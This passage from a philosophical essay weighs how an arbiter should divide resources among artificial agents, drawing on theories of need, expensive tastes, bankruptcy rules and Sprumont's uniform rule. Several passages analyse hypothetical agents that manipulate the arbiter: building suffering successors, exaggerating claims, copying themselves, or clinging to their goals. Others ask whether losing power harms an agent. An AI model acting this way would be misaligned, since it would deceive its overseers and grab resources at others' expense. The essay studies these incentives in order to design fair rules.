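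On the goal account, losing power harms an artificial agent only if its goal fails as a result, which is easy to miss because losing power looks like death. If another system makes the same paperclips while the agent is off, or if engineers can restart the agent from a saved copy and it meets its deadline, nothing has gone wrong for it. In Wiggins's terms, its need for power is then neither entrenched nor hard to meet by other means. The goal account gives power the importance of an urgent need only when nobody can restart or replace the system in time.

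If the agent is conscious, the quality of its experience matters more than its goal. Colton assumes, for simplicity, that a life has a value of 0 at moments when the person doesn't exist, and measures any stretch of life by its average. Suppose a machine also has a value of 0 while it is switched off. A machine whose running hours have a value of 4 then averages 2 if it is off for half the week, so if the adequate level is 3, it needs power for more of the week. Switching off a machine whose running hours have a value of −4 raises its average towards 0. That machine needs someone to change its running conditions or, failing that, to switch it off, even if its goal is to keep going.

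The agent that suffers when interrupted has the clearest claim, at least if Bentham or Singer is right. Its need has a limit, since an agent that nobody interrupts can't suffer from interruption. Philosophers of need distinguish a need from its satisfiers, the things that would meet it. Here the need is to avoid the suffering. A backup power supply is one satisfier, and a warning before each interruption might be another. Redesigning the agent so that stopping doesn't hurt might take fewer resources than either, though whether anyone should alter a mind to reduce what it needs is a separate question.

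### Needs that an agent gives itself

Frankfurt's example of the addict might suggest that going without metal harms C, since C can't stop wanting metal, just as the addict can't stop wanting the drug. But much of the harm to an addict who goes without usually comes from craving and withdrawal, which an unfeeling C wouldn't experience. C may also have more control than the addict, since some artificial agents could rewrite their goals. If C could choose to want less, Frankfurt would class its need with the need for a cinema ticket. C would refuse to make the change, because fewer paperclips is a worse result by its present goal, but being unwilling to give up a desire is a weaker constraint than being unable to.

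An agent that can rewrite itself can also use that ability to manipulate an arbiter. If the arbiter ranks suffering above unsatisfied goals, C has a reason to build a successor that suffers whenever it lacks metal. The successor would have a real need, unlike an agent that lies about its satiation point. Anyone who can copy such a system can also multiply its needs.

One response is luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off than others except through their own choices. A luck egalitarian would compensate a person born with a disease but might refuse to compensate someone who caught it through recklessness. Applied to C, this rule would remove any reward for deliberately creating need. Elizabeth Anderson and other critics find the rule harsh because it abandons people harmed by their own negligence. It is harsher still towards C's successor, which suffers because of a decision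 it never made. A fairer rule would relieve the successor's suffering and deduct the resources this takes from C's share, which works only if C still has a share.

### Need among the weights, or only agreement

Suppose a fourth agent, S, suffers when interrupted and needs 15 units for a backup supply that prevents interruptions. A, B and C are optimisers that feel nothing. An arbiter who gives absolute priority to needs gives S its 15 units first. The filling rule then gives A 10, B 100 and C 875.

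If the merged objective reflects only what the parties agree to, S's share depends on its power. S wants 1.5% of the stock, so under the filling rule it gets what it needs only if its weight is above 1.5% of C's. The arbiter could multiply the weight of any agent in need by ten, and S would then have to have only 0.15% of C's weight. This still does nothing for an S that has no power, because ten times zero is zero. Need protects the powerless only if it enters the objective separately, for example as a penalty that the arbiter subtracts from the weighted sum:

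w1·U1 + w2·U2 + w3·U3 − m × (S's suffering)

If S's suffering is 1 without the backup and 0 with it, and each unit reduces it by 1/15, S takes priority over C when m is above 1.5% of C's weight. The threshold is the same as before, but someone now sets m on moral grounds, and S doesn't have to obtain it through threats.

The unfeeling agents would have no reason to accept this term, since C would simply lose 15 units. They might accept it if one of the other parties cared about suffering. If B represented people who would use some of their own bargaining power to spare S, the agreement would reflect S's need as part of B's goal, with whatever weight B could obtain for it. Infants and animals already depend on others in this way, since they have needs but take no part in negotiations. C gets a large share by agreement even though it has no needs.

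If no agent in the merger has well-being, a penalty on suffering does not apply to any of them. An arbiter could still help A finish its task because someone else values the result, or because A would otherwise refuse the deal, but neither reason is based on A's need. The weights then have to come from agreement or from the interests of people outside the merger.

In practice an arbiter won't know which of these situations it is in. Colton argues that people need protection from dangers that may never strike, such as a bomb with a 70% chance of going off. With S there may be nobody to protect, but an arbiter can treat the probability in the same way. Under absolute priority, any chance that S feels anything, even one in a million, means the arbiter expects some suffering and serves S before anyone who merely wants something. Ten thousand systems like S would take the entire stock on that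 basis. If C's weight is 1, the weighted version serves a system with one chance in a million of feeling anything only when m is above 15,000. A weighted penalty therefore works better when it is unclear which machines can suffer, provided the arbiter can justify a particular value of m.

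## Whether an agent that can never be satisfied has the greater need

An unfeeling C has no needs in the sense of things it must have to avoid harm, but someone arguing on its behalf could appeal to its goal instead. Once A has 10 units and B has 100, each has everything it wants. Even if C holds the other 890, the amount it lacks is unlimited. If being badly off means being far from one's goal, C is the worst off of the three however the arbiter divides the stock, and a rule that helps the worst off first should help C first. The fact that C holds the most units does not refute this, since a patient who receives a great deal of expensive treatment can still be worse off than a healthy person who receives none.

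### Three ways to measure who is worst off

Whether the argument works depends on how the arbiter measures being badly off. If it counts the resources each agent holds, it gives each unit to whoever has least among those who can still use more. A, B and C rise together to 10 units, and B and C go on to 100. C then gets the remaining 790, for a total of 890, only because nobody else can use them. The weakness of this measure is that it ignores differences in what agents require, so the patient would get no extra help until the healthy person had stopped gaining.

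The arbiter could instead count the resources each agent still lacks. This measure needs a limit to C's goal, so suppose that C could use at most 1,000 units. A lacks 10, B lacks 100 and C lacks 1,000. C takes the first 900 units, which leaves it lacking 100, the same as B, and the two share the last 100 equally. B ends up with 50 and C with 950. A gets nothing, because its shortfall of 10 is never the largest. If C could use 1,100 units or more, it would take the whole stock.

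The measure that best fits the argument for C is the fraction of its goal that each agent has achieved. The three agents together want 1,110 units, so the arbiter can give each about 90% of what it wants, which is 9 units for A, 90 for B and 901 for C. If C could use 100,000 units, the common fraction would fall to 1%, and A would get about a tenth of a unit.

| What the arbiter equalises, as far as possible | C could use 1,000 units | C could use 100,000 | C has no limit |
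|---|---|---|---|
| Resources held | 10, 100, 890 | 10, 100, 890 | 10, 100, 890 |
| Resources still lacking | 0, 50, 950 | 0, 0, 1,000 | 0, 0, 1,000 |
| Fraction of the goal achieved | 9, 90, 901 | 0.1, 1, 999 | 0, 0, 1,000 |

Under the two measures that favour C, what the others get depends on how much C could use, even though this may never affect C's behaviour. While there are only 1,000 units, a C that could use 1,000 makes all the same choices as a C that could use 100,000. Yet if the arbiter equalises fractions, A gets about 90 times as much alongside the first C as alongside the second. If it equalises what agents lack, B gets 50 units alongside the first and none alongside the second.

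The bottom right entry is also less certain than it looks. If C's goal has no limit, any finite number of units is a zero fraction of it, so the arbiter can equalise fractions only by leaving A and B at zero too. An arbiter that cares about raising the lowest fraction, and not about equality itself, would instead satisfy A and B, because nothing it does can raise C's fraction. As on a zero-one scale with no end, it would have no reason to give C the rest.

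The argument on C's behalf has a serious problem. If more units bring C closer to its goal, C is better off with 890 than with none, and anyone making the argument has to show that it is still worse off than A would be with nothing. If they don't, giving them to C doesn't help the worst off, and taking them away doesn't harm C.

Another test is whether any agent would rather have someone else's share. *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences* (Thomson, 2014) surveys rules for agents who each have a favourite amount, and measures an agent's sacrifice in two ways, by its distance from that amount and by the fraction of it achieved. Rules that equalise either measure can leave some agents envying others, or worse off than under an equal split. Both problems arise here, since A, with 9 units, would swap with B or C and throw away what it couldn't use, and would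 also do better with a third of the stock. When the division is 10, 100 and 890, no agent wants to swap, and C would lose the most by swapping.

### The debate over expensive tastes

Philosophers have argued about a human version of C. Suppose one person is content with cheap beer and another is equally content only with fine wine. An arbiter who wanted everyone to be equally well off would have to give the wine drinker more money, which strikes many people as unfair. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow 2006) explains that such cases figure in arguments for several theories of justice. John Rawls proposed comparing people's shares of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which are useful whatever one happens to want. In 1981 Ronald Dworkin argued for equality of resources rather than welfare. On both views, the wine drinker does not get a larger share for having a more expensive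 taste.

In the running example, equal resources would give each agent a third of the stock. A and B have no use for most of their shares, and if the surplus passes to whoever can use it, A, B and C again end up with 10, 100 and 890. C is neither compensated nor penalised for being hard to satisfy.

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, examined the standards people use to decide whose claim is more urgent. A standard is subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. By a subjective standard, a collector who would go hungry to buy a rare stamp has a more urgent claim to the stamp than to food. Scanlon found that subjective standards often conflict sharply with our intuitions in this way, and that we seem to use objective ones. But he thought the reasons for using them were inconclusive and possibly circular.

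His doubt matters more for artificial agents than for people. Most people would agree that food is more urgent than stamps, even if they couldn't fully justify it. No such agreement exists about whether 10 units for A are more urgent than 10 more for C when neither feels anything. An objective standard could still rank S's suffering above both claims.

G. A. Cohen applied luck egalitarianism to tastes in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989). He argued that people have a claim to compensation for expensive tastes they were born with or acquired through their upbringing, but should bear the cost of tastes they chose to cultivate.

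Either side applies to C only if C's taste is expensive. Kaplow reserves the term for tastes that leave a person worse off than others with the same resources. Someone who buys a $10 good when others buy a $5 one has no expensive taste if the $10 good benefits them twice as much as the $5 one benefits the others. An insatiable goal need not be expensive either. If a unit does C as much good as it does A, with equal shares C is as well off as A up to 10 units and better off after that. C's goal is expensive only if C gets little from each unit, which makes it a poor converter, or if the arbiter measures how well off C is by the fraction of its goal achieved.

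Kaplow also points out that the cost of a taste depends on how many others share it, since high demand can raise prices. An unlimited desire for something nobody else wants takes nothing from the others, so C is a problem for A and B only because all three use the same units.

### Goals that others designed and goals that agents rewrote

C didn't choose its goal if engineers designed that goal or it emerged by accident in training, so Cohen's position seems to favour compensation. But a company that builds C to make paperclips will probably own the paperclips, so compensating C would reward the company for building an agent that is hard to satisfy. If the company is also a party to the merger, the arbiter could take C's extra units out of the company's share, so that whoever made the choice bears the loss.

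Kaplow notes that people insured against acquiring expensive tastes by accident might take less care to avoid them. Developers would likewise have less reason to prevent their systems from turning out insatiable if those systems received extra resources for it. Also, while some sum of money restores equality for a wine drinker, no sum does for C if the arbiter measures satisfaction as the fraction of a goal achieved, because C's goal has no end.

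An agent that rewrites its own goal looks like someone who deliberately cultivates a taste for wine, and neither side of the debate would compensate the agent. The problem may rarely arise among people. Kaplow finds that compensation gives no one an incentive to acquire an expensive taste. Even if society made everyone's welfare fully equal, a person who developed the taste would end up no better off, and with only partial compensation they would be worse off.

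This reasoning fails for an agent that judges the change by the goal it already has. Suppose C could use 1,000 units and gets 901, because the arbiter gives every agent the same fraction of what it could use. If C rewrites its goal so that it could use 100,000, it gets 999. The new C has achieved only 1% of what it wants, but its old goal is now almost 100% achieved, up from about 90%, provided the new version puts the units to the same use. A person who learns to love expensive wine has to live with the new taste, but an optimiser cares only about what the rewritten version will do.

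Some tastes fall between these cases because people didn't choose them but could change them and have decided to keep them. Kaplow counts these as voluntary. An agent that can rewrite itself but doesn't would fall into this group. But almost any agent that pursues a goal would, like C, decline to give it up. If declining counts as choosing, then A chose to want 10 units just as C chose to want everything, and no agent that can rewrite itself should receive compensation. If it doesn't count, the only agents responsible for their goals are those that changed them, and an arbiter would need to know agents' histories to identify them.

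A group of agents with modest needs can also make a claim that nobody could fully satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that digital minds and humans receive on equal terms. Digital minds could multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of running them, and the group's claim to support would then be "effectively insatiable", although each mind needs very little. If the fund paid everyone the same amount, the payment would fall below what keeps a human alive. If the money went where it did the most good, it would pay for a year of a digital mind's life before a day of a human's. Unlike a paperclip maximiser's claim, this one could rest on real need. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting how such claims arise and making the creators of new minds bear the cost, for example by requiring them to post a bond large enough to support each mind, or by rationing permits.

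### Dividing the stock like a bankrupt estate

If nobody can settle who is worst off, the arbiter can treat the three goals as claims on a stock that is too small to meet them all. Economists have studied this problem mainly through bankruptcy. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, began with a passage in the Babylonian Talmud about a man who dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors. It prescribes these payments:

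| Estate | Owed 100 | Owed 200 | Owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row is an equal split and the last is proportional to the debts, but the middle row puzzled commentators for two thousand years. One modern scholar suspected copying errors.

Aumann and Maschler explained the table using another Talmudic case, in which two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment, so only the other half is in dispute. They split that half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. In every row of the table, any two creditors divide their joint payment in this way. For example, the first two creditors in the middle row receive 125 together. The one owed 100 concedes the 25 beyond that claim, and they split the remaining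 100 equally, so they get 50 and 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that every bankruptcy problem has exactly one division with this property.

Put more simply, the same rule gives creditors equal amounts, up to half of what each is owed, when the estate is less than half the total debt. Above that point, creditors share the losses equally, but nobody loses more than half of what they are owed. Aumann and Maschler suggest a psychological reason for the switch. People who recover less than half a debt tend to write it off and be glad of whatever they get, while people who recover more think about what they have lost.

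Thomson (2014) surveys this rule and many others in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*. Three of them match the measures of being badly off. The constrained equal awards rule equalises what claimants receive, the constrained equal losses rule equalises what they fail to receive, and the proportional rule gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. In the next table, C's claim is capped at the whole stock of 1,000. The last column shows the result if B wants 600 units.

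| Rule | Claims of 10, 100 and 1,000 | Claims of 10, 600 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 10, 100, 890 | 10, 495, 495 |
| Proportional | 9, 90, 901 | 6, 373, 621 |
| Talmud | 5, 50, 945 | 5, 300, 695 |
| Equal losses | 0, 50, 950 | 0, 300, 700 |

The rules differ less than they seem to when A and B want little. Every rule gives C at least 890 units, because that much is left even if A and B receive everything they claim. The rules differ only in how they divide the 110 units that C claims along with A or B. Equal awards gives C none of these, the proportional rule gives it 11, the Talmud rule gives it 55, and equal losses gives it 60. Thomson describes another procedure that produces the Talmud division in this case. Creditors arrive in random order, and each takes its full claim until the money runs out. A arrives before C half the time, so it gets 5 units on average.

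Aumann and Maschler offer a reason for cutting C's claim to 1,000, beyond the convenience of removing an infinity. They suggest that any debt beyond the whole estate might be irrelevant, because "you cannot get more than there is". Under the equal awards and Talmud rules, the cut makes no difference. C receives 890 or 945 whether it claims 1,000 units, 100,000 or infinitely many, because A and B reach their limits first and C takes the rest. Thomson calls this property claims truncation invariance. The other two rules lack it, and without the cut they give C almost everything or all of it. The cut reduces C's claim to about nine times the size of A's and B's combined.

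Cutting claims down to the size of the estate would be hard on a real creditor under proportional division, which treats every dollar of debt alike. Someone who lent 100,000 gave up all of it, and the part of the debt that exceeds the estate is as valid as the rest. C has lent nothing and only wishes for the 100,000th unit, so ignoring that wish takes away nothing C ever had.

The same difference affects the choice between equal awards and equal losses. Aumann and Maschler report that the medieval scholar Maimonides used equal awards for bankruptcy and equal losses for an auction in which all the bidders back out and must compensate the seller. He was sharing out gains in the bankruptcy and costs in the auction. The arbiter is sharing out gains, since nobody owned the stock beforehand. To use equal losses, it would have to treat each unit that C doesn't receive as something C has lost.

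Thomson's survey contains another argument for equal awards. Suppose everyone who claims more than B had claimed only as much as B. The claims would then be 10, 100 and 100, and the stock could meet them. The shortage exists only because C asks for more than B, and Carmen Herrero and Antonio Villar proposed that a claimant in B's position should get its claim in full. They proved that equal awards is the only rule that meets both this condition and a second one. The second condition is that, if the stock turns out smaller than expected, the arbiter must reach the same division whether it starts again from the original claims or from the amounts it had already promised.

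This is persuasive when claims are wishes, but much less so when they are needs. The patient with the most expensive illness has the largest claim, so equal awards would make that patient bear the whole shortage.

Another reason to prefer equal awards here is how the rules respond to growth in the stock. If the stock were a million units, and the arbiter cut C's claim to a million, the proportional rule would give A and B more than 99.9% of what they want. The Talmud rule would still give them 5 and 50, and equal losses would give them 0 and 50. Because C claims the whole stock, A and B never get more than half of what they want under these two rules, however large the stock becomes.

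### Sprumont's uniform rule

An arbiter often has to ask agents how much they want, and most of these rules reward exaggeration. If C claims the whole stock, B can get its full 100 units by claiming about 112 under the proportional rule, or 200 under the Talmud rule or equal losses. Under equal awards, B gets its 100 units by claiming truthfully.

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved a general result about this. In his example, people who run a business together must divide a fixed amount of work. Each has a favourite share and is worse off the further they are from it in either direction. The uniform rule gives everyone their favourite share, subject to a limit that is the same for all. The limit is a cap if the favourite shares add up to more than the total, and a floor if they add up to less. The arbiter sets the limit so that the shares add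 up to the total.

Sprumont showed that this is the only rule with all three of these properties. It is efficient, meaning that no one gets more than their favourite share when there is too little to go round, or less than it when there is too much. It treats people the same whatever their names. And nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Serving people in a fixed order also leaves nothing to gain from misreporting, but it favours whoever is served first.

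The result is surprising because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had already shown that when there are more than two options, a voting method that never rewards lying must let one voter decide. Sprumont's rule escapes this because preferences with a single favourite amount are much simpler than preferences in general. De Frutos and Massó (1995), in *More on the Uniform Allocation Rule*, found that the rule is also the only one that satisfies both efficiency and a strong form of equality. Of all the efficient divisions, it picks the one in which the smallest shares, however many of them are counted, add up to as much as possible.

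In the running example, the cap is 890 and the division is 10, 100 and 890, the same as under equal awards. Lying doesn't help an agent because the other agents' reports determine the range of amounts it can have, and the rule in effect gives it the amount in that range closest to its own report. If the others report truthfully, A can have up to 450 units and takes 10, and B can have up to 495 and takes 100. C can have up to 890 and takes all of it, and would get no more by claiming a million. Since an agent can't change its own range, the best it can do is report the amount it really wants.

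Sprumont's agents dislike having too much, whereas A and B stop gaining once they have enough. Thomson notes that the two cases correspond if agents can throw away what they don't want. The proof that no other rule works relies on Sprumont's assumption, but the explanation of why lying doesn't help also holds for A and B, and for two linear agents. When E claimed that 999 units would satisfy it, maximizing the sum of zero-one scores gave it nearly everything. Under the uniform rule, E and C get 500 each whether E lies or not.

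The rule achieves this by ignoring almost everything about the agents except the amounts they claim. Conversion rates, weights and the shape of each agent's returns have no effect, so nobody has to choose a common scale, but the arbiter can't favour an agent that gains more from each unit. An agent can also still gain by copying itself. If C replaced itself with nine agents that each claimed at least 99 units, B's share would start to fall, and each further copy would reduce it more. Under proportional division, C gains nothing by splitting as long as the copies' claims add up to no more than its original claim, but an agent can increase its share by exaggerating its claim.

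The uniform rule also ignores why an agent wants its units. With only 60 units to share, A gets 10 while B and C get 25 each, even if B would be harmed without more. If the arbiter meets such needs first and applies the uniform rule to what remains, agents still gain nothing by lying about how much they want, but they have a new reason to lie about whether they would be harmed.
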